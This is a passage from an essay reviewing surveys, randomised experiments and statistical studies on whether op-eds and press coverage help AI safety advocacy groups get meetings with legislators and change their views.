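Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching institutions directly, thinks most policymakers have never heard of the risks. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, he complains that other groups act as if the hard part were persuasion, and so worry too much about respectability. If he is right, advocates should spend less time earning a reputation through the press and more time explaining the danger to one office after another.

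Both sides report the kind of ignorance Alfour describes. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. But an uninformed staffer still has to decide which strangers to meet for half an hour, and a group's reputation could affect that decision even if Alfour is right about the rest.

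The two groups disagree less than their language suggests. The Center for AI Policy spoke openly about catastrophe and avoided asking for a ban. ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, but it asked parliamentarians to sign a milder statement. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the statement urges the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. So the signatures ControlAI collected don't contradict the blank stares Green-Lowe reported. The two accounts suggest that many legislators will listen to frank talk about extinction when the proposed remedy is familiar, such as regulation or audits.

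Neither account establishes how American offices react today to a proposed ban on superintelligence. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025, and by September 2026 a senator and a representative had introduced a bill to ban it. Some staffers who once found the idea bizarre must now brief their members on it.

A more lasting disagreement concerns reputation. One reader who replied to Green-Lowe's appeal complained that AI safety lobbyists avoid saying what they mean in order to get access to the right people. The reader predicted that nobody will listen to them at the important moment, because they gained that access by keeping quiet. But a group that opens by asking for a ban may never get a second meeting. Which risk is greater depends on whether staff punish a group more for an extreme first request or for revealing a larger one later. None of these accounts covers the same offices for long enough to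 show which they do.

### Publicity or quiet work

Some advocates doubt that the field should put so much into publicity. The 2026 essay *The invisible side of AI governance* argues that most writing on strategy describes the "outsider game" of press work, statements and open letters because that is the part people can see. Much other work happens inside ministers' offices, international forums and government bodies. The essay describes a scale from insiders, who work in places such as a government AI safety institute, through semi-insiders, whose organisations deal with institutions and rarely address the public, to outsiders, who campaign openly for a particular policy. Its author started out mainly as an outsider, took time to discover other tactics, and now thinks the movement may be missing large opportunities by neglecting quiet work.

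Op-eds leave a more visible record than private advocacy. A published article stays online under its author's name, whereas Green-Lowe could not name the offices that accepted his edits without breaking Washington's norms of discretion. Anyone who compares campaigns by what they can find will therefore overcount press work and may give it too much credit. Outsiders also cannot check an insider's claim that a private conversation changed a policy, so weak claims can go unchallenged.

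Others want the field to shift effort from research to changing minds. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe estimates that the field has three governance researchers for every advocate, and argues that most of the research is too abstract to help in politics. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a similar case and proposes judging the field's work by how many minds it changes. Its author heads a think tank that does this kind of work, and discloses that interest. Both arguments support advocacy in general, including private briefings, rather than op-eds specifically.

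Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* comes closer to defending publicity. It argues that AI safety has traditionally excluded the public, although politicians respond to what they think their constituents want. It therefore recommends that advocates ally with people angry about present social and economic problems, even if that means losing some control of the message. Publicity would then work as Kollman described, by showing politicians that many voters care.

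Groups that lobby Congress usually combine public and private work in one campaign. *The invisible side of AI governance* describes ControlAI's briefings as hard to classify because they take place in private offices but involve legislators and are fairly visible. The Center for AI Policy deliberately combined the two kinds of work, and Green-Lowe claims that the public work improves the private work. The existence of semi-insiders, who work with institutions but rarely address the public, counts against a strong version of that claim. But ministries and regulators may choose their advisers differently from members of Congress, who have to face voters.

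### What staff say moves their members

Congressional staffers have answered survey questions about this for two decades, but none of the surveys below covered AI. The most detailed results are in the Congressional Management Foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011). The foundation, a nonprofit that advises Congress on management, surveyed 260 staffers in late 2010. It asked 194 of them, senior managers and staff who handle the mail, how much various contacts with the Washington office would influence a member who was undecided on an issue. For *Surround Sound* (2019), the Public Affairs Council asked 87 congressional staffers a similar question that was not limited to undecided members.

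| Type of contact | Congressional Management Foundation, 2010: "some" or "a lot" of influence | Public Affairs Council, 2019: "somewhat" or "very" influential |
|---|---|---|
| Constituents visit the Washington office | 97% | 83% |
| Individually written emails | 88% | Over 75% (any emails from constituents) |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 82% | 75% |
| Report from a prominent think tank | Not reported | 81% |
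| Letter to the editor | 80% (in a question about local offices) | In the 60s |
| Op-ed | Not reported | In the 60s |
| Newspaper's own editorial supports the position | 75% | Not reported |
| Identical form emails | 51% | Not reported |

In the earlier survey, about as many staffers said that letters to the editor have at least some influence as said so of a lobbyist's visit. But about half said the same even of identical form emails, and 53 per cent of those surveyed believed that most form email campaigns send messages without the constituent's knowledge or approval. The types of contact differed more in how many staffers said they have a lot of influence. Forty-six per cent said so of constituents' visits, compared with 10 per cent for a newspaper's editorial endorsement and 8 per cent for a lobbyist's visit.

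In the Public Affairs Council's survey, think tank reports rank well above op-eds, which fits the idea that congressional offices need help with the substance of policy. Small differences in the ranking mean little because, with 87 respondents, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. The question was also limited to prominent think tanks, so a young group with 14 papers on its website can't assume that staff will treat its work the same way.

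These surveys concern the member's position, the sixth step of the chain. Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts* (2014) covers the fourth step, the accepted meeting. It describes another report by the foundation, based on nearly 450 responses from legislative staff between 2010 and 2013. The main lesson is to bring a constituent, which one House scheduler called the office's top factor in deciding whether to grant a meeting. News coverage might still help a group with nobody from the district, but staff give much clearer support to finding a constituent than to placing an article.

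The preference for constituents is stable. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), the share of staffers who said that constituents' personal visits would influence an undecided lawmaker was 99 per cent in 2004, 97 per cent in 2010 and 94 per cent in 2015. But few people who work for an elected representative would tell a survey that voters don't matter, and the foundation exists partly to encourage citizens to contact Congress.

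### How well senior staff know their voters

Such answers can be far from reality, as *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) shows. The study surveyed the most senior aides, chiefs of staff and legislative directors, in August 2016. It drew answers from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 per cent. Over 80 per cent said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important in their advice to the member.

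The researchers then checked whether the aides knew those opinions. They asked each one to guess what percentage of people in the member's district or state agreed with statements on gun sales, carbon emissions, health care, infrastructure and the minimum wage. Compared with estimates from large opinion polls, the aides' guesses were poor on every subject. Ninety-one per cent of aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. On health care, every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

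Contact with interest groups may explain part of this. Aides who dealt more with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups tended to be less accurate. That is only a correlation, but in an experiment by the same researchers, aides were more likely to treat a message as representative of the district when it came from businesses than when it came from ordinary constituents.

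A second experiment asked aides about donations without revealing any individual's answer. Aides saw a list of statements and reported only how many applied to them. Some aides, chosen at random, saw one extra statement, about changing their opinion of a bill after a group donated to the member. The difference in average counts between those aides and the rest gives the share to whom the extra statement applies, which was about 45 per cent. Aides who wouldn't mention donations when asked directly may also give a more flattering account of other influences.

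Democratic and Republican aides also differed in whom they relied on. Nearly half of the Democrats called information from unions very or extremely important, compared with 7 per cent of the Republicans. For information from party leaders, the figures were 55 per cent of Democrats and 21 per cent of Republicans. So the same article could influence the two parties' aides differently depending on who endorsed its proposal, and an AI safety group that wants support from both parties needs more than one kind of ally.

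Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also interviewed 18 of their respondents in 2017. Offices generally logged every call, email, letter and fax in a database, sorted by issue. Staff used the totals in their recommendations on bills, and at weekly meetings they reviewed which subjects voters had raised most. An op-ed has no obvious place in this system unless it prompts constituents to contact the office. It would probably have more effect on those meetings if it appeared where the member's voters would read it and gave them a reason to get in touch.

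Senior aides know so little about their voters' views that good evidence of public opinion could be valuable to them. García Martínez used a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. She found that policymakers generally responded well to it, although some care about polls more than others. Aides' ignorance of their voters' views also makes offices easier to mislead, because they can't easily tell whether a loud campaign has popular support.

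### The missing refusals

Almost all of this testimony comes from people who agreed to a request. The parliamentarians in ControlAI's figures accepted a briefing, and the senior aides answered a survey that most of their colleagues ignored. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that their respondents resembled senior staff in general on most of the characteristics they could measure, though Democrats were overrepresented. They could not check whether people who answer surveys are also more open to strangers. To test the aides' candour, the researchers asked them what arguments other offices used when trying to persuade them. The answers broadly matched what the aides had said about themselves.

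Advocates could do something similar with their own records. Suppose that 40 per cent of offices accept a group's meeting requests in a quiet month, and 60 per cent accept after Politico quotes the group in a story about an AI accident. If the rate rose just as much for groups that nobody quoted, the accident explains the whole increase. To measure the quotation's effect, the group would need to count refusals as well as acceptances, and compare its results with those of a similar group that was not in the news. Neither Green-Lowe nor García Martínez reports how many offices turned them down.

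A group could avoid the problem by including a news story about itself in a randomly chosen half of its emails. Both versions would come from the same group in the same weeks, so neither the group's quality nor the state of the news would differ between the halves. If the story raised acceptances from 40 to 80 per cent, as in the invented example earlier, about 25 offices in each half would usually be enough to detect the effect. Detecting an increase from 40 to 50 per cent would take nearly 400 offices in each half, and Congress doesn't have enough offices for both halves if each member's office counts once.

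## Experiments on readers and legislators

Researchers have used randomised trials to study op-eds, news stories, emails to legislators and requests for meetings. The trials below test parts of Green-Lowe's claim, such as whether an op-ed changes its readers' opinions, which emails legislators open, and who turns up when a group asks for a meeting. None tests the whole claim, which would require randomising press coverage of an advocacy group and counting the meetings it gets.

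### How far an op-ed moves its readers

Coppock and colleagues tested five real libertarian op-eds, four by scholars at the Cato Institute and one by Senator Rand Paul. The writers argued that users should pay for Amtrak, the national passenger railway, and that veterans should get vouchers for private health care. They also defended Wall Street bankers, accused politicians of bullying scientists who doubt alarming claims about the climate, and called for a flat tax of roughly 14 per cent on incomes over $50,000.

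The researchers first recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker read either one op-ed, formatted to look as it would in the newspaper, or no op-ed, and then answered questions on all five subjects. The researchers asked the questions again ten and thirty days later, without showing the op-eds again.

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby then ran nearly the same trial on people who work in politics and policy. They emailed 32,498 people, including congressional staffers, state legislative staff, journalists, think tank scholars, lobbyists and financiers. They offered no payment, because many officials are not allowed to accept gifts, and they dropped the climate article to keep the groups large enough. According to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a list of corrections to the paper, 3,571 workers took part in the earlier trial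 and 2,181 professionals in this one, about one in fifteen of those emailed.

On average, reading an op-ed moved the workers' opinions towards the author's by 0.52 standard deviations, and the professionals' by 0.28. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.28 standard deviations takes someone from the middle of the range to about the 61st percentile. Coppock and colleagues also measured the share of people who were closer to the author's view than the typical worker who had not read an op-ed. Reading one raised that share by 20 percentage points among the workers and 12 among the professionals.

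About half of the effect remained after ten days, and among the workers it had faded no further by the thirtieth day. The researchers suspect that an op-ed briefly brings certain considerations to the front of readers' minds and also gives them information they retain. Democrats, Republicans and independents all moved toward the author's view, though among the workers Republicans moved further than Democrats.

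The effect on the professionals varied widely by article. The Wall Street article moved them by 0.57 standard deviations, but the flat tax article moved them by only 0.10, too little to distinguish from chance. They did become more favorable to a flat tax when asked about it directly. An advocate can't assume that any competent op-ed will persuade people in Washington.

Still, this is good evidence that one article can change the opinion of someone who deals with policy for a living. How far it applies to congressional staffers in particular is less clear, because the reported averages pool them with bankers and law professors. The trial also leaves out two things that advocates need:

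- The researchers put the article in front of people who had agreed to read it. In ordinary life a busy staffer would skip most op-eds, and Coppock and colleagues say that their estimates may represent an upper bound for this reason. They reckon that about 0.2 per cent of American adults read even the most successful op-ed.
- The questions concerned the policies and not the authors. A reader can come round to a flat tax without thinking any better of Rand Paul, and nobody asked the professionals whether they would now be more willing to meet someone from Cato.

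Coppock and colleagues estimate that an op-ed costs between 50 cents and $3 for each mind it changes, assuming around 400,000 readers. An AI safety group that cares only about Congress should count only the relevant staffers who read it. If the group pays $5,000 for an op-ed, 200 of those staffers read it, and the 12-point effect holds for them, the article brings 24 staffers to the author's side, at about $208 each. That is still cheap by the standards of Washington lobbying, but the figure depends on all 200 staffers reading the article.

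A news story may do less than an op-ed to change what people want. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. Volunteer readers browsed what looked like the usual home page, to which the researchers had added either a true news item of a few sentences or a false version of it. They ran separate experiments on crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, each with about 3,250 to 4,300 people, and corrected the false items immediately afterwards.

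The items strongly affected what the volunteers believed to be true. Of those who saw the accurate crime story, 68.5 per cent knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 per cent of those who saw the false one. But the two groups hardly differed in their political attitudes or policy preferences on any of the four subjects.

Two features of the trials may explain the contrast with the op-eds. The American workers spent two to four minutes reading an argument for a policy, while the Germans glanced at a few lines of fact. The German questions were also only loosely related to the stories. After an item on national crime figures, for instance, the survey asked people how safe they felt walking alone in their own neighbourhood at night. Even so, the results suggest that a staffer who reads a news report of an AI accident may learn that it happened without becoming more supportive of mandatory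 audits. An op-ed that uses the accident to argue for audits has a better chance of persuading her.

### What the outlet's name adds

According to signalling theory, a staffer should respond more to an article in a selective newspaper than to the same article on a group's own website. In the experiments closest to this comparison, which used members of the public, the outlet mattered less than the theory might suggest.

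Anand and colleagues also showed some volunteers the same items as sponsored content, which anyone can buy and the site's editors don't check. They attributed it to a website they had invented. The crime item changed the share of people with the right answer by 33.3 percentage points when it appeared in the news section, and by 23.7 when it was sponsored. Editorial standing therefore made a difference, but the item still had about 70 per cent of the effect when it came from an unknown sponsor. The pattern was similar for the other subjects.

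In *When do sources persuade*, researchers invented a news outlet, varied how credible its description made it seem, and gave people op-eds attributed to it. Descriptions that made the outlet seem more credible raised trust in it for up to ten days. But the researchers found just some evidence that this trust made the op-eds more persuasive, and only on the more partisan topics. They call the findings mixed.

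An outlet's reputation may matter more for getting an article read than for persuading its readers. According to *Influence of unknown media on public opinion*, people tend to avoid outlets they haven't heard of. But when they do read an unknown outlet's coverage, it influences them about as much as an established outlet's coverage of the same issue, partly because they don't trust established outlets much. If staffers behave similarly, a prestigious newspaper helps mainly at the second step of the chain, where a staffer notices the article, and less at the fifth, where she listens with an open mind. An office's daily press clippings probably strengthen this effect, since they are more likely to include a national newspaper than a small charity's blog.

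These experiments weaken the idea that a respected outlet makes an argument much more convincing. They don't test what a staffer infers about the group behind an article, which matters more for signalling theory. She can judge an article's reasoning by reading it, but she has much less information when deciding which of thirty unfamiliar groups to meet.

### Whether coverage gets the public talking

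Publicity could also reach legislators through voters. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area such as immigration, jobs or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks when they expected similar news, and randomly picked one for publishing the articles. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016 and compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

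Roughly three extra articles produced about 13,000 extra posts over a week, an increase of 10.4 per cent for the whole week. The researchers' headline figure of 62.7 per cent compares the week's extra posts with a single average day. The increase was largest on the day after publication and had vanished by about the sixth day. It came partly from more people joining in. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved by 2.3 percentage points in the articles' ideological direction.

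That is a large response to a few articles in small outlets, and a major newspaper might achieve much more. King and colleagues saw discussion of water quality rise by over 300 per cent for a day after the *New York Times* reported on fracking and drinking water, though this was an informal observation, not an experiment. Some of the articles in their experiment could have been opinion pieces, but they don't report a separate effect for those. They also favoured publishing in quiet weeks, when an article has less competition.

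A bill can sit in committee for a year or more, so a burst of posts that fades within a week will help advocates only if it coincides with a decision or if they can repeat it. King and colleagues argue that collective public expression has a powerful impact on officials, but they did not measure how any legislator responded. A Twitter post also probably won't enter an office's log of constituents' messages unless the person who wrote it contacts the member too.

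Constituents' emails are logged, but they are now easier to fake. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which researchers sent state legislators emails written by people and by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and compared the response rates. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. Legislators responded less often to GPT-3's emails on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. They responded slightly more often to its emails on education, though chance could explain the education difference.

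Models have improved greatly since GPT-3, so offices today would presumably find it even harder to tell the difference. If staff come to distrust emails, they may give more weight to other evidence of public concern, such as a visit from constituents or a letter in the local paper from someone whose identity the editor has checked. None of these trials tested this, and it would help AI safety groups only if they have supporters in the districts of the legislators they want to persuade.

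### What legislators open

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. The emails invited legislators to a webinar in December. The researchers randomly varied two features of the emails, which produced six versions.

The researchers varied the main content of the emails. Some offices got a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Others got expert information, which consisted of neutral facts and a link to a fact sheet. The control group got basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied the emphasis. Some emails stressed economic and technological competition, and others stressed ethical and social consequences.

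Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link to read more, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28 per cent higher among offices that got expert information and 34 per cent higher among those that got a narrative. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical emphasis worked as well as the economic one, and according to their own summary, this was true regardless of party.

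These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many control offices engaged. If 5 per cent did, the rates in the other two groups would be 6.4 and 6.7 per cent, and an advocate who contacted 500 offices could expect about seven to nine extra responses. If 20 per cent did, the rates would be 25.6 and 26.8 per cent, and the advocate could expect about 28 to 34 extra responses.

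In effect, the think tank did worse when it introduced itself, as it did in the control email, than when it offered something to read. That suggests that an unfamiliar group should lead with its subject rather than its credentials. But the control email also gave offices less reason to click, since a link to an organisation's home page is less interesting than a story about a wrongful arrest. And because every email came from the same think tank, the trial can't show whether a better-known one would have got more responses.

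Clicking a link takes a second and attending a webinar perhaps an hour. Neither commits a legislator to anything, and a junior aide may have done both. So the trial shows how to get an office's attention, which is useful but very far from getting a legislator's vote.

The study also took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, which makes it old for research on AI policy. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI legislation. If the subject attracted legislators because it was unfamiliar, emails like these may stand out less now that legislators often hear about AI. The finding about party may also be out of date. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and examined debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Their premise was that early AI policymaking appeared bipartisan, but later developments made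 it uncertain whether this would last.

Schiff and Schiff also found that legislatures with more professional staff and longer sessions engaged more. Congress has far more staff than any state legislature, which might make its offices more receptive. But it also attracts far more lobbyists, so an email from a think tank faces more competition.

In *Which information do politicians pay attention to*, Senninger and Seeberg come closer to testing whether news coverage gets politicians' attention. About four weeks before an election, they emailed party candidates and offered them a report on either climate change or public schools. Each email highlighted one of four things about the problem, chosen at random: public concern, rival parties' attention to it, news stories, or statistics. Statistics and public opinion drew the most interest, according to *Why Politicians Click*, a summary of the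 study.

So even during an election campaign, when politicians have good reason to watch the press, news stories about a problem were not what attracted them most. This suggests that press clippings are not especially good at getting their attention, and that an AI safety group writing to an office might do better to open with a poll or a striking number. The finding doesn't directly contradict Green-Lowe, because his claim is about coverage of the group and these emails concerned coverage of the problem.

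Material that attracts legislators more than the alternatives may still have little effect. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online dashboard with estimates of their constituents' opinions. Despite extensive efforts to reach them, only 11 per cent opened it in one experiment and 2.3 per cent in another. The legislators who opened it were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

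Kalla and Porter's results are discouraging for advocates who hope that a good poll will win over offices that misjudge their voters. They suggest that most legislators won't look at such information when it is sent as a link, and that those who do may still misjudge their voters. García Martínez had a better reception for her poll in Britain, but she presented it in person to people who had already agreed to see her. Advocates may therefore need to get a meeting before their evidence can help.

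### Who comes to the meeting

The best experiment on access to Congress tested campaign donations rather than press coverage. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation that wanted House members to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO asked for meetings with the offices of all 191 representatives of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, around a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend.

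The researchers varied only how the email described these people. It called them campaign donors in 64 randomly selected offices and constituents in the other 127. It did not name them or claim that they had given to that representative. The organisation sent each office one reminder and did not contact it again. The table shows the most senior person who attended.

| Most senior person at the meeting | Email mentioned constituents | Email mentioned donors |
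|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Washington legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other district staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| No meeting | 56.7% | 51.6% |

People described as constituents met the member or the chief of staff in 2.4 per cent of offices, and those described as donors did so in 12.5 per cent. If meetings with the next most senior staff are included, the figures are 5.5 per cent (7 of 127 offices) and 18.8 per cent (12 of 64). Differences of this size would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but with so few meetings the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger.

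The word "donors" had much less effect on whether a meeting happened than on who attended. About 48 per cent of offices agreed to meet donors and 43 per cent agreed to meet constituents, a gap that chance could easily produce. If press coverage works the same way, a group that only counts its meetings, as the Center for AI Policy did with its 406, would fail to measure most of the benefit unless it also recorded the rank of the person it met.

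These figures also include the number of refusals, which advocates' own accounts leave out. With two emails and some ordinary constituents, CREDO Action got a meeting with someone in more than four out of ten offices. It had around 3.5 million members and offered to bring local voters, so a small AI safety group with neither would probably get fewer meetings. But the result makes Akash Wasil's success with cold emails in 2023 easier to believe, and suggests that getting some kind of meeting isn't the main obstacle.

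An op-ed wouldn't necessarily have the same effect as a donation. A donor might fund the member's next campaign or an opponent's, while an op-ed writer can offer only an argument and perhaps some publicity. Kalla and Broockman also note that offices may have seen the mention of donors as a sign that the organisation cared more about the bill. Offices could interpret an op-ed the same way, particularly an expensive one.

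The experiment provides little evidence about whether better access helped the bill, because only nine representatives cosponsored it during the study. The proportion who did so was the same in both groups, and several of their offices had never answered the meeting request.

A group could measure the same outcome by mentioning its director's recent op-ed in a random half of its meeting requests. If the op-ed increased access to senior staff as much as the word "donors" did, around 200 offices might be enough to detect the effect. An effect half as large would probably require more offices than one party has in one chamber, so the group would have to approach both parties or repeat the trial in a later Congress.

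### From a briefing to support for a bill

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured whether legislators supported particular bills, an outcome closer to lawmaking. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in an unnamed Southern state. As he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. He briefed each legislator on four of the bills, picked at random for that legislator.

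This design is clever because it compares each legislator's support for the four bills in the briefing with the same legislator's support for the other twelve. The result therefore isn't distorted by some legislators supporting almost everything and others very little. The design also gave the researcher about 300 pairs of a legislator and a briefed bill from only 75 people.

The briefings made legislators more likely to support a bill. Zelizer attributes this to reduced uncertainty, since a legislator who doesn't understand a bill has good reason not to support it. The effect was greatest for bills that matched the legislator's ideology. Cues from colleagues also mattered, and a briefing combined with a cue raised support by more than the sum of their separate effects. In another of his experiments, group discussion between legislators appeared to reduce the partisan divide in support for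 bills.

As Hall and Deardorff would predict, help was most useful to legislators who were already inclined to agree. But they argued that lobbying mainly lets allies work harder for positions they already hold, whereas these legislators took positions they would not otherwise have taken. This distinction may matter less in practice, because a good briefing can win over a legislator who would like an audit bill if she understood it.

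For an AI safety group, this is the most encouraging of the experiments because it shows that information can change what legislators do, but it supports briefings, not op-eds. Zelizer also had advantages that an outside advocate would lack. He was working for a group of legislators, so their colleagues had less reason to doubt his motives. The briefings covered bills about veterans, which probably face less organised opposition than a bill to regulate AI developers. State legislators also often have few staff of their own, so a short explanation may be more useful to them than to a senator with sixty employees.

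The interaction with cues suggests that a briefing might achieve more after a respected member of the legislator's own party has published an op-ed, if the op-ed acts as a cue. But the cues in the experiment came from fellow legislators whom the recipient knew, and it is unclear whether a newspaper article would have the same effect.

### The steps that experiments have reached

The table lists the closest result for each step between an op-ed and a changed bill. In most rows, the researchers tested something other than an op-ed or studied people other than congressional staff.

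| Step | Nearest experimental result | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A newspaper publishes the article | None | Whether editors accept serious groups' articles more often than others |
| 2. A staffer notices it | 11% and 2.3% of legislators opened an online dashboard (Kalla and Porter) | How many staffers read an op-ed unprompted |
| 3. She recognises the group's name | None | Whether an article makes the name stick |
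| 4. The office accepts a meeting | Mentioning donors brought more senior people (Kalla and Broockman) | Whether mentioning press coverage does the same |
| 5. She listens with an open mind | Op-eds moved policy professionals by 0.28 standard deviations (Coppock and colleagues) | Whether readers also think better of the author |
| 6. The member supports the proposal | Briefings in person raised support for bills (Zelizer) | Whether articles, or briefings by outside advocates, do so |
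| 7. The text of a bill changes | None | Any effect of publication on wording |

Multiplying these effects together would give an unreliable estimate of an op-ed's overall effect, because they come from different people, in different years, who responded to different things. A staffer who accepts a meeting because of an op-ed may be more open to persuasion than the average professional in a survey, or may have been persuaded already.

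Green-Lowe's claim that articles change minds directly has solid experimental support, at least for people who read them. None of these trials tests the indirect effect on trust and meetings, which he gave more weight. Evidence is missing from the third step onward. That step, recognition of the group's name, would be fairly cheap to study. Researchers could send an op-ed to a random half of a few hundred staffers, wait two weeks, then ask all of them which advocacy groups on a list they recognize and which they would agree to meet.

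## Statistical studies of media coverage and lawmaking

If newspapers print more about AI in one month and congressional committees hold more hearings on it in the next, the coverage may have prompted the hearings. But the planned hearings may instead have prompted the coverage, because committee staff told reporters about them in advance. Or an AI accident may have prompted both, with newspapers reacting faster than committees. An advocate who placed an op-ed in the first month would see the same sequence in all three cases and could sincerely take credit for the hearings.

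Randomising the timing of articles solves this problem, as King and colleagues showed with small outlets, but nobody can randomise years of reporting on Congress, so researchers who study that coverage use substitutes. Some compare politicians who get more or less coverage because of where newspapers happen to sell or which cable companies carried a channel. Others measure how much several groups say about a subject each week and check whose attention rises first. The geographic comparisons are more convincing about cause and effect, but the work on AI uses the weekly counts.

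### Whose attention to AI rises first

For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", all from January 2017 to December 2019. He used keywords to identify three frames, or ways of presenting the issue: innovation (economic growth and productivity), ethics (bias, accountability, human rights and safety), and competition (mostly rivalry with China).

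The table shows how much one group's weekly output rose when another group had a week with one standard deviation more messages than normal. An asterisk marks results that chance would produce less than one time in twenty.

| Frame | Congress's tweets when the public is busy | Congress's tweets when the *Times* is busy | *Times* articles when Congress is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages about AI | +22.4%* | +13.1%* | +8.5%* |
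| Innovation | +20.2%* | +18.0%* | +9.0%* |
| Ethics | +13.1% | +13.6% | +6.1% |
| Competition | +3.7% | +3.7% | +1.2% |

These figures compare activity within the same week, so they can't establish whether the newspaper or Congress acted first. The newspaper's apparent influence on Congress is slightly larger than the reverse, but both are small. A busy week at the *Times* coincided with less than one extra tweet from the whole of Congress.

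Schiff therefore ran a second analysis, which predicts each group's output from what all three groups did in the previous two weeks. The newspaper leads Congress, in a statistical sense, if last week's articles help to predict this week's tweets by members, even after allowing for the members' own recent tweets. The public led Congress by this test, and accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in members' attention to AI. The newspaper's lead was smaller and borderline, with a margin of error that included zero.

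Even a clear lead would leave some doubt about the cause. If a striking AI product appears on Monday, enthusiasts may tweet about it that day and members of Congress a week later, without having read the enthusiasts' tweets. For this kind of reason, Schiff warns against reading the same-week results as causal. He adds that members may have few ways to hear about AI except through the media, the public and one another. That seems too optimistic, since companies and advocacy groups were also briefing them.

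The "public" in this study is people who put #AI in a tweet, who are presumably more likely than most voters to work in the field or follow it closely. Schiff thinks they probably also differ from the academics and civil society groups that focus on AI ethics, which would explain why they tweeted more about innovation. He cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics which found that the general public does not lead Congress's priorities. AI may have been an exception, or its enthusiasts may have been acting as a kind of expert audience.

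The ethics row matters most for AI safety advocates because safety falls under that frame. Neither the public nor the newspaper had a clear influence there. But the estimates are fairly large, and members posted so few tweets about AI ethics each week that random variation could easily have hidden a real effect.

Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half, while among the public it rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Something other than public enthusiasm must have drawn members to the subject. It may have been newspapers, since the share of *Times* articles on AI that touched on ethics grew from around 70 to over 90 per cent, or it may have been researchers and campaigning groups. We would expect this trend if expert advocacy worked, but members may equally have been responding to scandals or copying each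 other.

Schiff also found that public tweets had more effect on members who were already active on social media and on AI. This agrees with Van Aelst and Walgrave's view that politicians mainly take up coverage of issues they already care about.

All of this predates ChatGPT. Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame has since become more popular, so the relationships he measured may have changed.

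State legislators seem to take more of their agenda from Congress than from regional media. *Bottom Up?* analysed more than 122 million tweets that state and national political actors sent in 2018 and 2021 about policy issues in general. State lawmakers consistently responded to debates among members of Congress. There was also strong evidence that they responded to the public in their own states, but they responded only moderately to regional media. A group that wants a state AI law may therefore benefit when Congress debates AI, even if no federal bill results.

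A legislator can tweet about AI in a minute without asking staff to study a proposal, so these studies describe the very beginning of the process that advocates hope to start.

### Local newspapers and how hard members work

The geographic studies measure behaviour that takes more effort than tweeting. Newspapers sell wherever it is profitable, while politicians and courts draw legislative districts for other reasons, so newspaper markets and districts don't always match. One legislator's district may make up most of a newspaper's market, while a neighbouring legislator shares a newspaper with twenty colleagues and seldom appears in it. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) used this mismatch to study the US House, and *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers, 2025) applied the same idea to all 98 partisan state chambers from 2000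 to 2022.

To calculate how closely newspaper markets overlap with a district, the researcher multiplies each newspaper's share of sales in the district by the share of that paper's readers who live there. The sum across all papers is a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the newspaper market and the district match perfectly, which gives reporters a strong reason to cover that district's legislator.

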